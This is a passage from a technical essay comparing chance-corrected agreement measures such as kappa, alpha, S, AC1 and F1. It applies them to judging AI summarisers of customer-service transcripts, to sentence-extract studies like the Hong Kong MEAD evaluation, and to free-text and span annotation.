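|---|---|---|---|
| Promises found, out of 50 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pi | 0.57 | 0.47 | −0.14 |
| Alpha | 0.57 | 0.47 | −0.14 |
| S | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AC1 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

S gives the same score to the summariser that finds every refund promise and the one that finds none, because both match the judge on 75% of transcripts. AC1 scores the useless one, which finds none, well above the other, so anyone choosing by AC1 alone would pick it.

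AC1 is also inconsistent with its own model. If the raters tossed coins on 70% of the transcripts, they would disagree on about 35%, but the summariser and the judge disagreed on only 15%. Westover and colleagues point out that, in Gwet's model, raters disagree only on hard items, and on half of those. The best estimate of r is therefore twice the disagreement rate, or 0.30. Agreement by luck is then 0.15, and the coefficient Gwet was trying to estimate is (0.85 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.82. They find that AC1 is close to this target when agreement is very high or very low but biased in between.

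If r is 0.30, the raters knew the answer on 70% of the transcripts, the same value as S. Moss proves that whenever raters in doubt choose evenly among the categories, S equals the share of items on which two raters agree because they know the answer.

Another weakness of S and AC1 is that adding a category nobody uses raises the score. Scott noticed this in S in 1955. If the company added "refund refused" to the list and neither side ever chose it, S would rise from 0.70 to 0.78 and AC1 from 0.77 to 0.82, while kappa, pi and alpha would not change.

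### Do raters guess?

The main objection to kappa, pi and alpha concerns how people behave. Brennan and Prediger argued in 1981 that equal rates are the best model of chance when nobody knows beforehand how common each category is. Zhao, Liu and Deng turned doubts about chance models into a general attack on the assumptions behind agreement measures. Applied to kappa, the objection has four steps:

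1. Kappa removes the agreement that two raters would reach if they labelled every item at random, at their own label rates.
2. Honest raters label at random only when they can't tell what the answer is.
3. Their label rates therefore mostly reflect the items. The judge answered "no" 75% of the time because 75% of the transcripts contain no refund promise, and this is no evidence that the judge guessed.
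4. Kappa therefore removes agreement that the raters earned by reading.

The critics illustrate this with a procedure that no sensible rater would follow. For each transcript, the summariser and the judge each draw a marble marked yes or no, with odds set by their own label rates. If the marbles match, both give that answer without reading the transcript. Otherwise, both read it and answer honestly. On average, they would settle 130 of the 200 transcripts by marbles and read the other 70, and kappa would be the share of those 70 on which they agree.

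It is hard to dispute that honest raters guess only when in doubt, and kappa's formula can be derived from that assumption as well as from the marbles. Suppose the judge is always right, and the summariser knows the answer on 57% of transcripts and guesses on the rest, answering yes a quarter of the time because a quarter of conversations contain a promise. Kappa is then 0.57, exactly the share of answers the summariser knows. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), a paper on forensic examiners, derives this result, and Moss proves a general version for several raters of unequal skill. Kappa can therefore measure knowledge even if raters don't always guess, but only under the strong assumption that when they guess, they give each answer at its true rate.

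In Krippendorff's view, reliability concerns whether the labels carry information about the items, so his defence doesn't depend on how anyone guesses. His guide *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) describes two situations in which alpha is zero: the observers cannot tell the items apart, or they assign labels drawn at random from the pool. Only the second involves random labelling. On this view, expected agreement is the level at which the labels carry no information about the items, rather than a count of lucky matches.

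Artstein and Poesio take the same position. Reliability implies being able to distinguish between categories, they argue, and when one category is very common, a rater who distinguishes nothing can still agree often and be right often. (This is also why kappa can be low when agreement is high.)

Krippendorff wrote that his critics had been "led astray by strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". They replied in *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* (2018) that every measure they had reviewed makes unrealistic assumptions about raters, and that his alpha makes the most.

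The two camps disagree largely because they ask different questions. The critics want to know how much of the observed agreement was luck, and for that purpose 0.65 is almost certainly too high for the refund table. Krippendorff wants to know whether the labels distinguish one item from another. A company checking a summariser usually needs to answer Krippendorff's question, since the always-"no" summariser never guesses but still tells the company nothing about any transcript. But the critics are right that kappa shouldn't be described as the share of agreement that isn't due to luck.

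### Tests against known reliability

*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment meant to settle the matter. More than 300 people in 53 cities looked at bars on a screen and judged which was longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew the right answers. They formed 9,950 pairs of ratings and drew from these to build 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each.

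The sessions varied in three ways. There were two, four, six or eight categories. The two longest bars differed in length by one to eight pixels, and a one-pixel difference is very hard to see. The right answers were split between these two bars 50 to 50, 75 to 25 or 99 to 1.

The other bars were so short that raters in doubt would guess only between the two longest. Two people who both guess are as likely to agree on the wrong bar as on the right one, so the researchers doubled the rate of wrong agreement to get true chance agreement. They subtracted this from observed agreement and called the remainder true reliability. On average, observed agreement was 0.685, true chance agreement 0.130 and true reliability 0.555.

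| Measure | Average value (true reliability: 0.555) | Average error | Variation in true reliability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.685 | 0.130 | 84% |
| AC1 | 0.600 | 0.093 | 72% |
| S | 0.556 | 0.096 | 69% |
| Kappa | 0.240 | 0.324 | 31% |
| Alpha | 0.241 | 0.323 | 31% |
| Pi | 0.237 | 0.327 | 31% |

Raw agreement tracked true reliability better than any measure that corrects for chance. Kappa, pi and alpha came last and behaved almost identically. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement averaged 0.573, more than four times the true figure. From the easiest comparisons to the hardest, true chance agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.38, while kappa's estimate fell from 0.63 to 0.51.

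Kappa also fell from 0.37 when the right answers were evenly split to 0.04 when they were split 99 to 1, although true reliability hardly changed. As Scott predicted, adding categories that were practically unused inflated S and AC1. When the number of categories rose from two to eight, most of them practically unused, S rose from 0.40 to 0.64 and AC1 from 0.47 to 0.66, while true reliability rose only from 0.54 to 0.58.

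These are large effects, measured on real people. They do show that kappa is a bad estimate of what Zhao and colleagues call reliability, but that definition already assumes that raters either know or guess, which is the point in dispute. It also isn't on kappa's scale. An ideal measure that knew the true chance agreement of 0.130 and put it into the usual formula would give (0.685 − 0.130) / (1 − 0.130) = 0.64, not 0.555. (The paper mistakenly states that such a measure would come out too low.)

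The design also favoured measures that assume raters who guess are equally likely to pick any answer. The raters did not know which bar was usually the longest, so they couldn't base their guesses on how common each answer was. A radiologist who knows that a disease is rare can guess this way, as can a judge who has read thousands of customer-service transcripts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a follow-up with raters who know what to expect.

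Simulations have mostly favoured S as well. Moss simulated groups of 2 to 20 raters who knew the answer about 82% of the time on average and guessed otherwise. When raters guessed each category at its true rate, kappa was exactly right and S was off by about 0.01. When their guessing rates were far from the true rates, kappa could be off by more than 0.3, while S was off by 0.02 to 0.03. However, S would do worst when all raters strongly favour the same category in their guesses, and this seldom happened in the simulations.

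*Factors affecting intercoder reliability* (2013), an earlier simulation, also found the two-category version of S better than kappa, pi, alpha and AC1. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared measures on a million two-by-two tables and rejected kappa in favour of S and AC1. But it used S as the benchmark for the other measures, so it was unlikely to find fault with S.

### When a language model guesses

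A language model answers about each transcript separately, without a set number of yeses and noes to give, and at its most repeatable setting it gives nearly the same answers each time. It therefore isn't literally "guessing at its own label rate".

A model that has no basis for an answer can still answer consistently. The small Qwen model that favoured answers in one position was, in effect, guessing by a fixed default rather than at random. A summariser's default is usually to leave things out. If it misses the sentence in which the agent promises a refund, the summary doesn't mention refunds, and anyone using it to answer whether a refund was promised puts "no". Neither a coin toss nor the summariser's overall label rate describes this well.

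With a judge who is always right, the refund table itself shows what default would fit. Suppose the summariser either knows the answer or falls back on a default, and is equally likely to know whether or not there was a promise. Moss's results then give the share it knows as (p_o − p_e) / (1 − q), where p_e is Cohen's and q is the sum of the judge's squared label rates:

(0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.25² − 0.75²) = 0.20 / 0.375 = 0.53

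The summariser would label 53% of transcripts correctly without guessing and guess "yes" on about one in seven of the others. This would account for all 20 missed promises and all ten false alarms, whereas guessing by coin toss would have produced more false alarms than misses. The summariser labels 20% of all transcripts "yes", so even here it does not guess "yes" at its overall label rate. Kappa, at 0.57, is fairly close to the share labelled without guessing, while S and AC1 are much too high.

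The same calculation gives 67% for the summariser that flagged 100 transcripts, whose guesses would all be "yes". This measure ranks it above the original summariser, although kappa ranks it below. The always-"no" summariser scores 0%.

These figures depend on assumptions that an analyst can't test from the table. A summariser may recognise an ordinary conversation much more reliably than it spots a promise buried in a long one, in which case no single rate describes how often it "knows" the answer. An analyst can examine the default directly by replacing the sentences that settle the question with "[inaudible]" and counting how often the summary still reports a refund.

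Little research exists on this. Zhao and colleagues note only that designers can program a machine with expectations about how common each answer is, and that these can be much clearer and more consistent than a person's. That could make the problem worse. All five chance models assume that two raters guess independently when in doubt, but a summariser and a judge built on similar models may agree because they default to the same answer.

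### Which figures to report

James advises researchers to choose a measure that suits the task, report a confidence interval with it and examine the pattern of disagreements. The guide lists kappa as highly sensitive to unequal label rates, alpha as moderately sensitive and AC1 as only slightly sensitive. Kappa and AC1 do differ in this way, but with two raters alpha is about as sensitive as kappa. In the bar experiment, alpha fell from 0.37 to 0.05 as the split became more extreme, almost exactly as kappa did.

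Moss recommends publishing kappa together with S. If the two are close, the choice of chance model matters little. In one of his examples, four raters sorted 50 breast cancer biopsies into five categories, and kappa was 0.57 and S was 0.60. On the refund table, kappa is 0.57 and S is 0.70, a gap that gives the reader reason to look at the label rates.

Several papers from 2026, including *ragR* and *Whose Safety?*, report AC1 next to kappa when they compare models with people or with each other. These two do so because kappa falls when one label dominates. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) also reports PABAK, whose expected agreement is independent of the label rates, but mistakenly describes AC1 as having this property.

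*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) warns against comparing AC1 values with kappas or applying kappa's verbal scale to AC1. On that scale, as used in *Whose Safety?*, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The refund summariser's agreement would be moderate by kappa and substantial by AC1, although both are calculated from the same labels. The summariser that never reports a refund would also have substantial agreement, with an AC1 of 0.68.

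## Sentence extracts, where chance can be calculated

The chance models disagree because nobody knows how a rater labels an item when in doubt. This matters much less with extracts, where each source sentence is either "in" or "out". If a summariser must pick a fixed number of sentences, a computer can pick the same number at random, and we can count how often its picks match the judge's. This procedure is exactly what Cohen's chance model describes, since it assigns a fixed number of "in" labels without regard to what the sentences say.

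### Extracts of equal length

Suppose the summariser and the judge both select the same share r of the sentences, and the judge also chose a share P of the summariser's sentences. (With extracts of equal length, P is both the precision and the recall.) Both sides then select rP of all the sentences, the summariser alone selects r(1 − P), and the judge alone selects another r(1 − P). They disagree only on the last two groups, so

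p_o = 1 − 2r(1 − P)

p_e = r² + (1 − r)² = 1 − 2r(1 − r)

Subtracting gives p_o − p_e = 2r(P − r), and 1 − p_e is 2r(1 − r). Dividing one by the other leaves

kappa = (P − r) / (1 − r)

Random extracts have an average P of r, so kappa measures how far the summariser has moved from random picking towards a perfect match. Suppose the summariser and the judge each pick eight sentences from a transcript of 40, and four of their choices match. Then r is 0.20, P is 0.50 and kappa is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. Random picking would match 1.6 of the eight on average, but about 4% of random extracts would match four or more, so one transcript is weak evidence that the summariser does better than chance.

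Expected agreement is very high for short extracts, at 0.68 when both sides select 20% of the sentences and 0.905 when they select 5%. Two 5% extracts with no sentence in common still agree on 90% of the sentences, because both leave those sentences out. At this length, raw agreement therefore ranges only from 0.90, for an extract that shares no sentences with the reference, to 1 for a perfect match.

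Kappa, pi and phi are identical here because the label rates are equal. But for a random 5% extract, Bennett's S would be 0.81 and Gwet's AC1 would be 0.90. These scores are too high for a procedure known to be random, whatever one thinks about how people guess.

For extracts of the same length, kappa ranks summarisers in the same order as precision. Kappa is more useful for comparing extracts of different lengths, because matching half of the judge's sentences is harder when the judge selects fewer. A precision of 0.50 gives a kappa of 0.47 at a length of 5%, 0.375 at 20% and only 0.17 at 40%.

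The short formula fails if the extracts differ in length. If the summariser picks five of the 40 sentences and the judge picks eight, including all five, precision is 100% but kappa is 0.73 (p_o = 0.925, p_e = 0.725).

### The Hong Kong experiment

*Evaluation challenges in large-scale document summarization* (Radev, Lam and colleagues, 2003) reports one of the first large comparisons of this kind. The researchers used a corpus of 18,146 Hong Kong news documents, mostly announcements by the local administration, each in English and Chinese. Their main tests covered 20 groups of documents on topics such as fire safety and flower shows. Three judges scored every English sentence from 0 (irrelevant) to 10 (essential), and the researchers built an extract for each judge from the highest-scoring sentences.

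Two of the summarisers were MEAD and Websumm. MEAD, which Radev had helped to develop, favours sentences close to the central vocabulary of the text, while Websumm favours sentences with many links to other sentences. For comparison, the researchers also took sentences from the beginning of each document ("lead") and at random. The table gives precision, averaged over the judges.

| Precision at length | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
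|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with one another | 0.187 | 0.246 | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.579 |
| MEAD | 0.160 | 0.231 | 0.351 | 0.420 | 0.519 |
| Websumm | 0.310 | 0.305 | 0.358 | 0.439 | 0.543 |
| Lead | 0.354 | 0.387 | 0.447 | 0.483 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.094 | 0.113 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.432 |

The precision of random extracts should be close to r, but at the 5% length it is 9.4%. A companion paper on the same corpus, *Developing Infrastructure for the Evaluation of Single and Multi-document Summarization Systems* (Saggion, Radev and colleagues, 2002), gives the average length of an English document as 16.2 sentences. Five per cent of that is less than one sentence, and an extract must contain at least one, so the real share was larger than 5%, which explains the higher precision.

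The random row can therefore be used as r. At the 20% length, the formula gives (0.379 − 0.224) / (1 − 0.224) = 0.20 for the judges, which is close to the published kappa of 0.194.

| Published kappa at length | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with one another | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.194 | 0.225 | 0.274 |
| MEAD | 0.109 | 0.136 | 0.168 | 0.192 | 0.230 |
| Websumm | 0.138 | 0.128 | 0.146 | 0.159 | 0.192 |
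| Lead | 0.180 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.261 |
| Random | 0.064 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 |

(The two papers disagree about one of these values. Saggion and colleagues give 0.127 as the judges' kappa at 10%, not 5%.)

### Why random extracts scored above zero

Radev and colleagues state that a random process has a kappa of 0 by definition, but their random extracts score from 0.064 to 0.137, almost exactly half the judges' figure at every length.

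This happened because they calculated the summarisers' kappas with a pooled coefficient of Fleiss's type, applied to "three humans and a system (i.e. four judges)". Four raters form six pairs, and three of those pairs contain only human judges. Half of each summariser's score is therefore the judges' agreement with one another.

All four raters select the same number of sentences, so expected agreement is the same for every pair, and the pooled kappa is the plain average of the two kinds of agreement. The summariser's own kappa with the judges is then

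2 × pooled kappa − judges' kappa

The paper doesn't give these values, but they follow from its table:

| Recalculated kappa with the judges | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAD | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Websumm | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Lead | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Random extracts now score 0, as they should, which is good evidence that pooling was the problem. MEAD's score falls from 0.168 to 0.14 at the 20% length. The summarisers' ranking doesn't change, but the gap between each summariser and the judges doubles.

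One of the paper's conclusions does change. Radev and colleagues observe that agreement improves with summary length. This is true of the judges and MEAD, but Lead stays near 0.23 throughout, and Websumm does worse at 40% than at 5%. The published kappas for Lead and Websumm rose because the judges' agreement with one another rose.

Pooling doesn't explain everything. From 20% upwards, Websumm has higher precision than MEAD but lower kappa, which is hard to reconcile if both systems' extracts were the same length and came from the same documents. Perhaps the Websumm extracts were not quite the required length, or the two tables cover different sets of documents. The recalculated values are therefore no more reliable than the table they were calculated from.

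### Is random selection the right baseline?

Lead, which selects sentences without regard to what they say, beat MEAD and Websumm at every length, on both precision and kappa. At lengths up to 20%, its kappa with the judges was also higher than the judges' kappa with one another.

Radev and colleagues explain that this usually happens when judges choose different but early sentences. At the 5% length, most extracts would have been a single sentence. If each judge picks the opening sentence 35% of the time and otherwise picks any of 15 others with equal probability, Lead matches a judge 35% of the time and two judges match each other 15% of the time. The observed figures were 35% and 19%. A summariser that always picks the most popular sentence can agree with the judges more often than they agree with each other, so the judges' agreement with one another is not an upper limit on a summariser's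 score.

Beating random selection is therefore easy. Mitra, Singhal and Buckley called random selection "the weakest possible baseline" in *Automatic Text Summarization by Paragraph Extraction* (1997). They had two people each choose about a fifth of the paragraphs, and at least five, from each of 50 encyclopaedia articles, then compared the choices of four algorithms with those of each person. They concluded that the best algorithms did as well as a person, because their overlap with a person's choices was 46%, the same as the overlap between the two people. But for each article, the algorithms' figure counts only the person whose choices the algorithm matched better. Averaged over both people, the overlap is about 38% for the best algorithm, 39% for the opening paragraphs and 31% for a random selection that always included the first paragraph.

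News summarisers had the same difficulty. *The Potential and Limitations of Automatic Sentence Extraction for Summarization* (Lin and Hovy, 2003) reports that most systems in the US government's 2001 and 2002 evaluations were only as good as the opening of the article. On word overlap with a human summary, one of the top systems scored 0.465, and roughly the first 100 words of the article scored 0.456.

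Lead is better treated as a competing summariser than as a model of chance, because writers often put the main point first and a summariser may be right to prefer early sentences. If lead's precision replaced r in the formula, a summariser that matched lead's precision would score 0. At the 20% length in the Hong Kong data, MEAD would score (0.351 − 0.447) / (1 − 0.447) = −0.17, and the judges would score −0.12 with one another. It would be odd to say that three people who had read the documents agreed less often than chance.

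Lead's advantage also depends on counting only identical sentences as matches. Radev and colleagues also tried relative utility, which uses the judges' scores from 0 to 10 to give credit for sentences that a judge rated highly but didn't include. At the 5% length, MEAD scored 0.78, lead 0.72, random extracts 0.67 and the judges 0.80. MEAD was evidently finding sentences that the judges thought nearly as good as their own choices. Search engines also ranked documents more accurately from MEAD's extracts than from lead's. These results are a reason to prefer MEAD if a summary should contain important sentences rather than match one judge's exact selection.

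#### Removing position and length

*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) examines how much agreement remains after accounting for sentence position. Both researchers work at Glasp, which runs a highlighting service. They used 120 web documents, each with passages that at least 12 people had highlighted for their own use. They labelled roughly the most-highlighted 15% of sentences in each document as marked, and had each summariser keep 20%.

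They then compared each marked sentence with unmarked sentences of similar length and position in the same document. The score is the difference between how often a summariser keeps the marked sentences and how often it keeps the matched unmarked ones. Matching on length is necessary because marked sentences tend to be longer. When the researchers simulated summarisers that chose sentences only by position and length, a control for position alone wrongly found an effect in 20% to 36% of cases.

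Lead's advantage fell from 0.097 without matching to 0.003 with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.196, keeping 38% of the marked sentences and 20% of their neighbours. A word-counting method from 1958 scored 0.088. For comparison, the researchers scored a single reader against the rest of the crowd in the 92 documents where a reader had marked enough sentences. The reader scored 0.182 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.184 on the same documents.

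A preference for early sentences therefore doesn't fully explain the model's agreement with readers, which is far from complete. The plain kappa between GPT-5.4 and the crowd, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.19. The matched score also varies with the length of the extract, falling to 0.083 when GPT-5.4 keeps only 5% of the sentences. Because the highlights are public, the model may have seen some of them in training. The researchers compared older highlights with newer ones and found no sign of this, but they acknowledge that the test is weak.

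They also point out that their result seems to contradict *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), which found only a weak match between models' and people's judgements of importance. In that study, 18 experts rated questions that a summary might answer, and the paper warns that such ratings may not reflect what people put in the summaries they write. Highlighting a page for oneself is a different task again, so both results may be right.

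### People choose different sentences

Low agreement between judges is an old finding. *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (Rath, Resnick and Savage, 1961) compared people with programs that selected sentences by their frequent words. The people varied less than expected by chance but much more than the programs, which nearly all made the same choices. People and programs agreed very little. Agreement among similar programs is therefore not evidence that any of them selects the sentences a reader would.

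Passonneau and Nenkova (2003), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, describe early research in which six people each chose 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. On average, all six agreed on only 1.6 sentences per article. When they repeated the task, they chose the same sentences only 55% of the time.

However, unanimity among six people is a strict test. If an article had 100 sentences, six random selections of 20 would almost never have a sentence in common, so even 1.6 shared sentences is far above chance. On the same assumption, the 55% corresponds to a kappa of (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.44 between a person's first and second attempts. A summariser is unlikely to match a judge's selection much more closely than the judge could reproduce it, unless it favours the sentences that the judge picks every time.

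Resnick (1961) suggested in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences* that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences. Lin and Hovy calculate that a document of 100 sentences has more than 75 million possible five-sentence extracts.

Agreement also depends on the kind of text. In *Data Reliability and Its Effects on Automatic Abstracting* (1997), Nomoto and Matsumoto had 112 students choose the most important 10% of sentences in Japanese newspaper texts. Average kappa was 0.26 for news reports, 0.16 for editorials and 0.12 for columns. These values aren't comparable with the Hong Kong ones, because kappa was calculated over the students' choices instead of over sentences. The study compared each student's earliest pick with the other students' earliest picks, the second with the second, and so on. If one student chose sentences 1 and 3 and another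 chose 3 and 7, this method finds no match, although both chose sentence 3.

The same overlap can correspond to different values of kappa, depending on the article's length. The 46% overlap between Mitra and colleagues' two readers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33 in an article of 25 paragraphs, where each reader chose five. In the study's shortest articles, which had 13 paragraphs, five is 38% of the paragraphs, and the same overlap would give a kappa of only 0.12.

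People agree much better when they look for something definite. For *MAPLE* (2026), by Chu, Damm and colleagues, two annotators read 20 abstracts of melanoma trials and marked the sentences relevant to each of 16 topics. Their average kappa was 0.80 overall and at least 0.93 for who funded the trial, whether it was blinded and where it was registered, but only 0.44 for the comparison treatment, which is hard to pick out in trials that combine several drugs. These averages are somewhat inflated because Chu and colleagues counted finding nothing on a topic as perfect agreement when both annotators did so. Even so, a company comparing extracts of its customer-service transcripts would probably get more consistent labels by asking for the sentences that record a promise than for the most important ones.

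## Free-text summaries, where chance has no obvious definition

A computer can pick sentences from a transcript at random, but it can't pick a random summary, because nobody has a list of every possible summary. Suppose an analyst treats each whole summary as a label. If the summariser writes "the agent agreed to refund the customer" and the judge writes "the company will return the customer's money", the labels differ. Over 200 transcripts, the two would probably never write exactly the same text, so observed agreement, expected agreement and kappa would all be 0, however good the summaries were.

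Analysts either break the summaries into claims and count the shared ones, or keep the texts whole and score how similar they are.

### Claims that neither side mentions

Suppose the summariser and the judge each summarise the same long transcript. Their summaries share 30 claims, the summariser makes another 10, and the judge makes another 20. These counts match those in the refund table, but the items are now claims from a single transcript. To complete the table, the analyst also needs the number of claims that neither summary makes, which nobody can count.

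That number depends partly on where one claim ends and the next begins, since "the customer rang twice on Tuesday" could be one claim or three. An analyst who divides the transcript more finely will find more omissions, and kappa will rise.

| Claims neither side mentions | Observed agreement | Shared claims expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 33.3 | −0.29 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 18.2 | 0.44 |
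| 140 | 0.85 | 10.0 | 0.57 |
| 1,400 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| 14,000 | 0.998 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

Two people who picked 40 and 50 claims at random from a total of 110 would share about 18, so sharing 30 isn't very impressive. From a total of 1,460, they would share one or two. The first row has only 60 claims, so they would share about 33 by chance, and kappa is negative because 30 is fewer than that.

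Kappa levels off, however. Let a be the number of shared claims, b and c the numbers that only one side makes, and d the number that neither makes. For a two-by-two table, Cohen's formula becomes

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / ((a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d))

Dividing the top and bottom by d gives

kappa = 2(a − bc/d) / ((a + b)(1 + b/d) + (a + c)(1 + c/d))

As d grows, every fraction with d underneath shrinks towards 0, leaving

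2a / (2a + b + c) = 60 / 90 = 0.67

This is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (here 0.75) and recall (0.60). The medical informatics researchers George Hripcsak and Adam Rothschild pointed out in 2005 that kappa approaches F1 as the number of shared negatives grows. Evans (2025) demonstrates this in *F-measure* on a table with 227 shared positives and 81 that only one side found. Kappa is 0.675 with 192 shared negatives, and it approaches the F1 of 0.849 as the shared negatives rise to almost 40,000.

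Calculating F1 therefore does not require d, but F1 is the highest value that kappa could take. Whether 0.44 or 0.66 is fairer depends on which claims the summariser or the judge might seriously have included. Leaving out the colour of a parcel takes no skill, because no sensible summary would mention it. If only 110 claims were worth considering, 0.44 is fairer.

An analyst who wants a true kappa has to fix the list of candidate claims beforehand. With a list of key facts, like the one Zhou and colleagues used to measure completeness, the analyst could count the claims that both the summariser and the judge left out. Kappa would then depend on the list, and claims outside it, including invented ones, would not count.

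F1 also gives every shared claim the same weight. Almost every customer-service summary includes the claim that a customer contacted the company about a problem, so two summaries of different calls would share it. The argument that chance overlap vanishes in a large pool holds only if no claims are much more common than others.

### Passages with free boundaries

The same difficulty arises when two people mark the important passages in a transcript and choose for themselves where each passage begins and ends. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation*, propose a chance model for this task. It keeps the number and length of each person's passages but moves them to random positions, with every arrangement equally likely. They calculate the average F1 over these random arrangements and put it into kappa's formula:

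corrected F1 = (F1 − chance F1) / (1 − chance F1)

Corrected F1 would equal Cohen's kappa for single words if the marked words could scatter freely instead of staying together in passages. Keeping the passages whole can make the two measures differ considerably.

In one of the paper's examples, two people mark passages in a 20-word text. One marks three passages of two, three and four words, and the other marks the same passages with one extra word each. F1 is 0.86, chance F1 is 0.53 and corrected F1 is 0.69, close to the word-level kappa of 0.71. If they instead mark one block each, of nine and twelve words, F1 and kappa stay the same but corrected F1 drops to 0.60, because two blocks of that size must overlap in a 20-word text.

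Adding ten unmarked words to the first text lowers chance F1 to 0.35 and raises corrected F1 to 0.78. The paper proves that chance F1 tends to 0 as the text becomes much longer than the marked passages, as it does for claims. If two people each mark 200 words of a 10,000-word transcript, chance F1 is about 0.02, so correcting for it makes little difference.

The correction has more effect on short texts. Li and colleagues applied it to eleven systems that find names of people, places and organisations in 3,453 sentences. F1 ranged from 0.785 to 0.932 before correction and from 0.730 to 0.913 after it, but the systems' ranking over the full collection didn't change.

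Many researchers use several measures instead of one chance model. For *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), two annotators worked independently on ten court cases, with no agreed set of passages. The researchers paired the annotators' passages to maximise total similarity, then calculated an F1 that gives partial credit when boundaries differ. They also calculated a version of Krippendorff's alpha over the full text, because the F1 only scores passages after pairing and doesn't measure how well the annotators agreed on dividing up the text.

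### A list of claims drawn from many summaries

Teufel and van Halteren, in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, could count omissions because they collected many summaries of the same text. They had 50 summaries of a BBC report on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, and 20 of an article on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, each about 100 words long. They divided the summaries' content into "factoids", splitting a piece of information only when some summary gave one part of it without the other. They needed separate factoids for the attack, the death and the gun because one summary said that Fortuyn "was killed" and another that he "was shot dead".

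Each item for kappa paired one factoid with one summary, and two annotators decided whether the summary contained the factoid. The 153 factoids and 20 summaries of the Kuwait article gave 3,060 items. A factoid missing from one summary had appeared in another, so even when both annotators said "no", a person had thought the factoid worth mentioning.

Kappa was 0.87 for the Kuwait summaries and 0.86 for the Fortuyn ones. When two raters disagree this rarely, the size of the list has little effect on kappa. The published agreement figures imply an F1 of about 0.89 for the Kuwait summaries, so adding any number of items that both raters omitted would have raised kappa by no more than about 0.02.

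These kappas show that two people can agree on what a given summary says, but not that two summaries of one article have the same content. Agreement was also lower when the annotators drew up the list of factoids themselves. Kappa was then 0.70, and it rose to 0.81 after they corrected slips of attention. The annotators also divided some content differently. One treated Iraq leaving Kuwait "soon/when situation stabilises" as a single factoid, and the other treated it as two. Teufel and van Halteren linked such factoids and counted each link in each summary as an item, but acknowledged that it isn't obvious what an item should be.

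The list of factoids also kept growing, with no sign of levelling off after 20 or 50 summaries, because new summaries added information and split existing factoids. Summaries by 16 automated systems required a few more factoids, including one for the false claim that Iraq had invaded Saudi Arabia.

Rankings based on a single reference summary were unreliable. When the researchers ranked the summaries by their overlap with one person's summary and then with another's, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.20 in one experiment and 0.48 in another. When each ranking used ten reference summaries, the correlation was 0.76, and with 20 it was 0.91. An F1 score between a summariser and one judge's free-text summary may therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge.

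### Comparing distances between texts

Comparing whole texts avoids the need for a list of claims. The analyst needs a distance function, which gives 0 for identical texts and higher values for less similar ones. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, compare distances within items, between two people's texts for the same item, with distances between items. A text written for another item stands in for a random one. In its general form, Krippendorff's alpha is

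alpha = 1 − (average distance within items) / (average distance between items)

If similarity is 1 minus distance, this is kappa's formula rearranged.

The test used 2,490 English translations of 250 Japanese sentences and four distance functions. Levenshtein distance counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other, while BLEU and GLEU are based on shared words and phrases. BERTScore uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words or texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers.

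| Distance function | Alpha | KS | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| BLEU | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GLEU | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The alphas are very low even for usable translations. Two good translations of one sentence can be worded very differently, though they are nearly always more alike than translations of different sentences. Alpha compares only the average distances within and between items, so it doesn't measure how much the two sets of distances overlap. The paper gives two hypothetical datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33, although the distances mostly overlap in one and barely overlap in the other.

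Braylan and colleagues propose two measures of this separation. Sigma is the share of distances within items that are unusually small, meaning that fewer than 5% of distances between items would be smaller. It is 0.26 for the first hypothetical dataset and 0.98 for the second. KS, named after the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the shares of the two groups that fall below a given distance, and takes the largest gap. (The paper describes KS as 1 minus the test's p-value, but with thousands of distances that would be almost exactly 1, so the published values are evidently the gap itself.)

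They recommend choosing the distance function with the highest KS and then reporting sigma. On the translations, KS ranks the four functions as earlier research would suggest, while alpha ranks Levenshtein, the crudest, above BLEU and GLEU.

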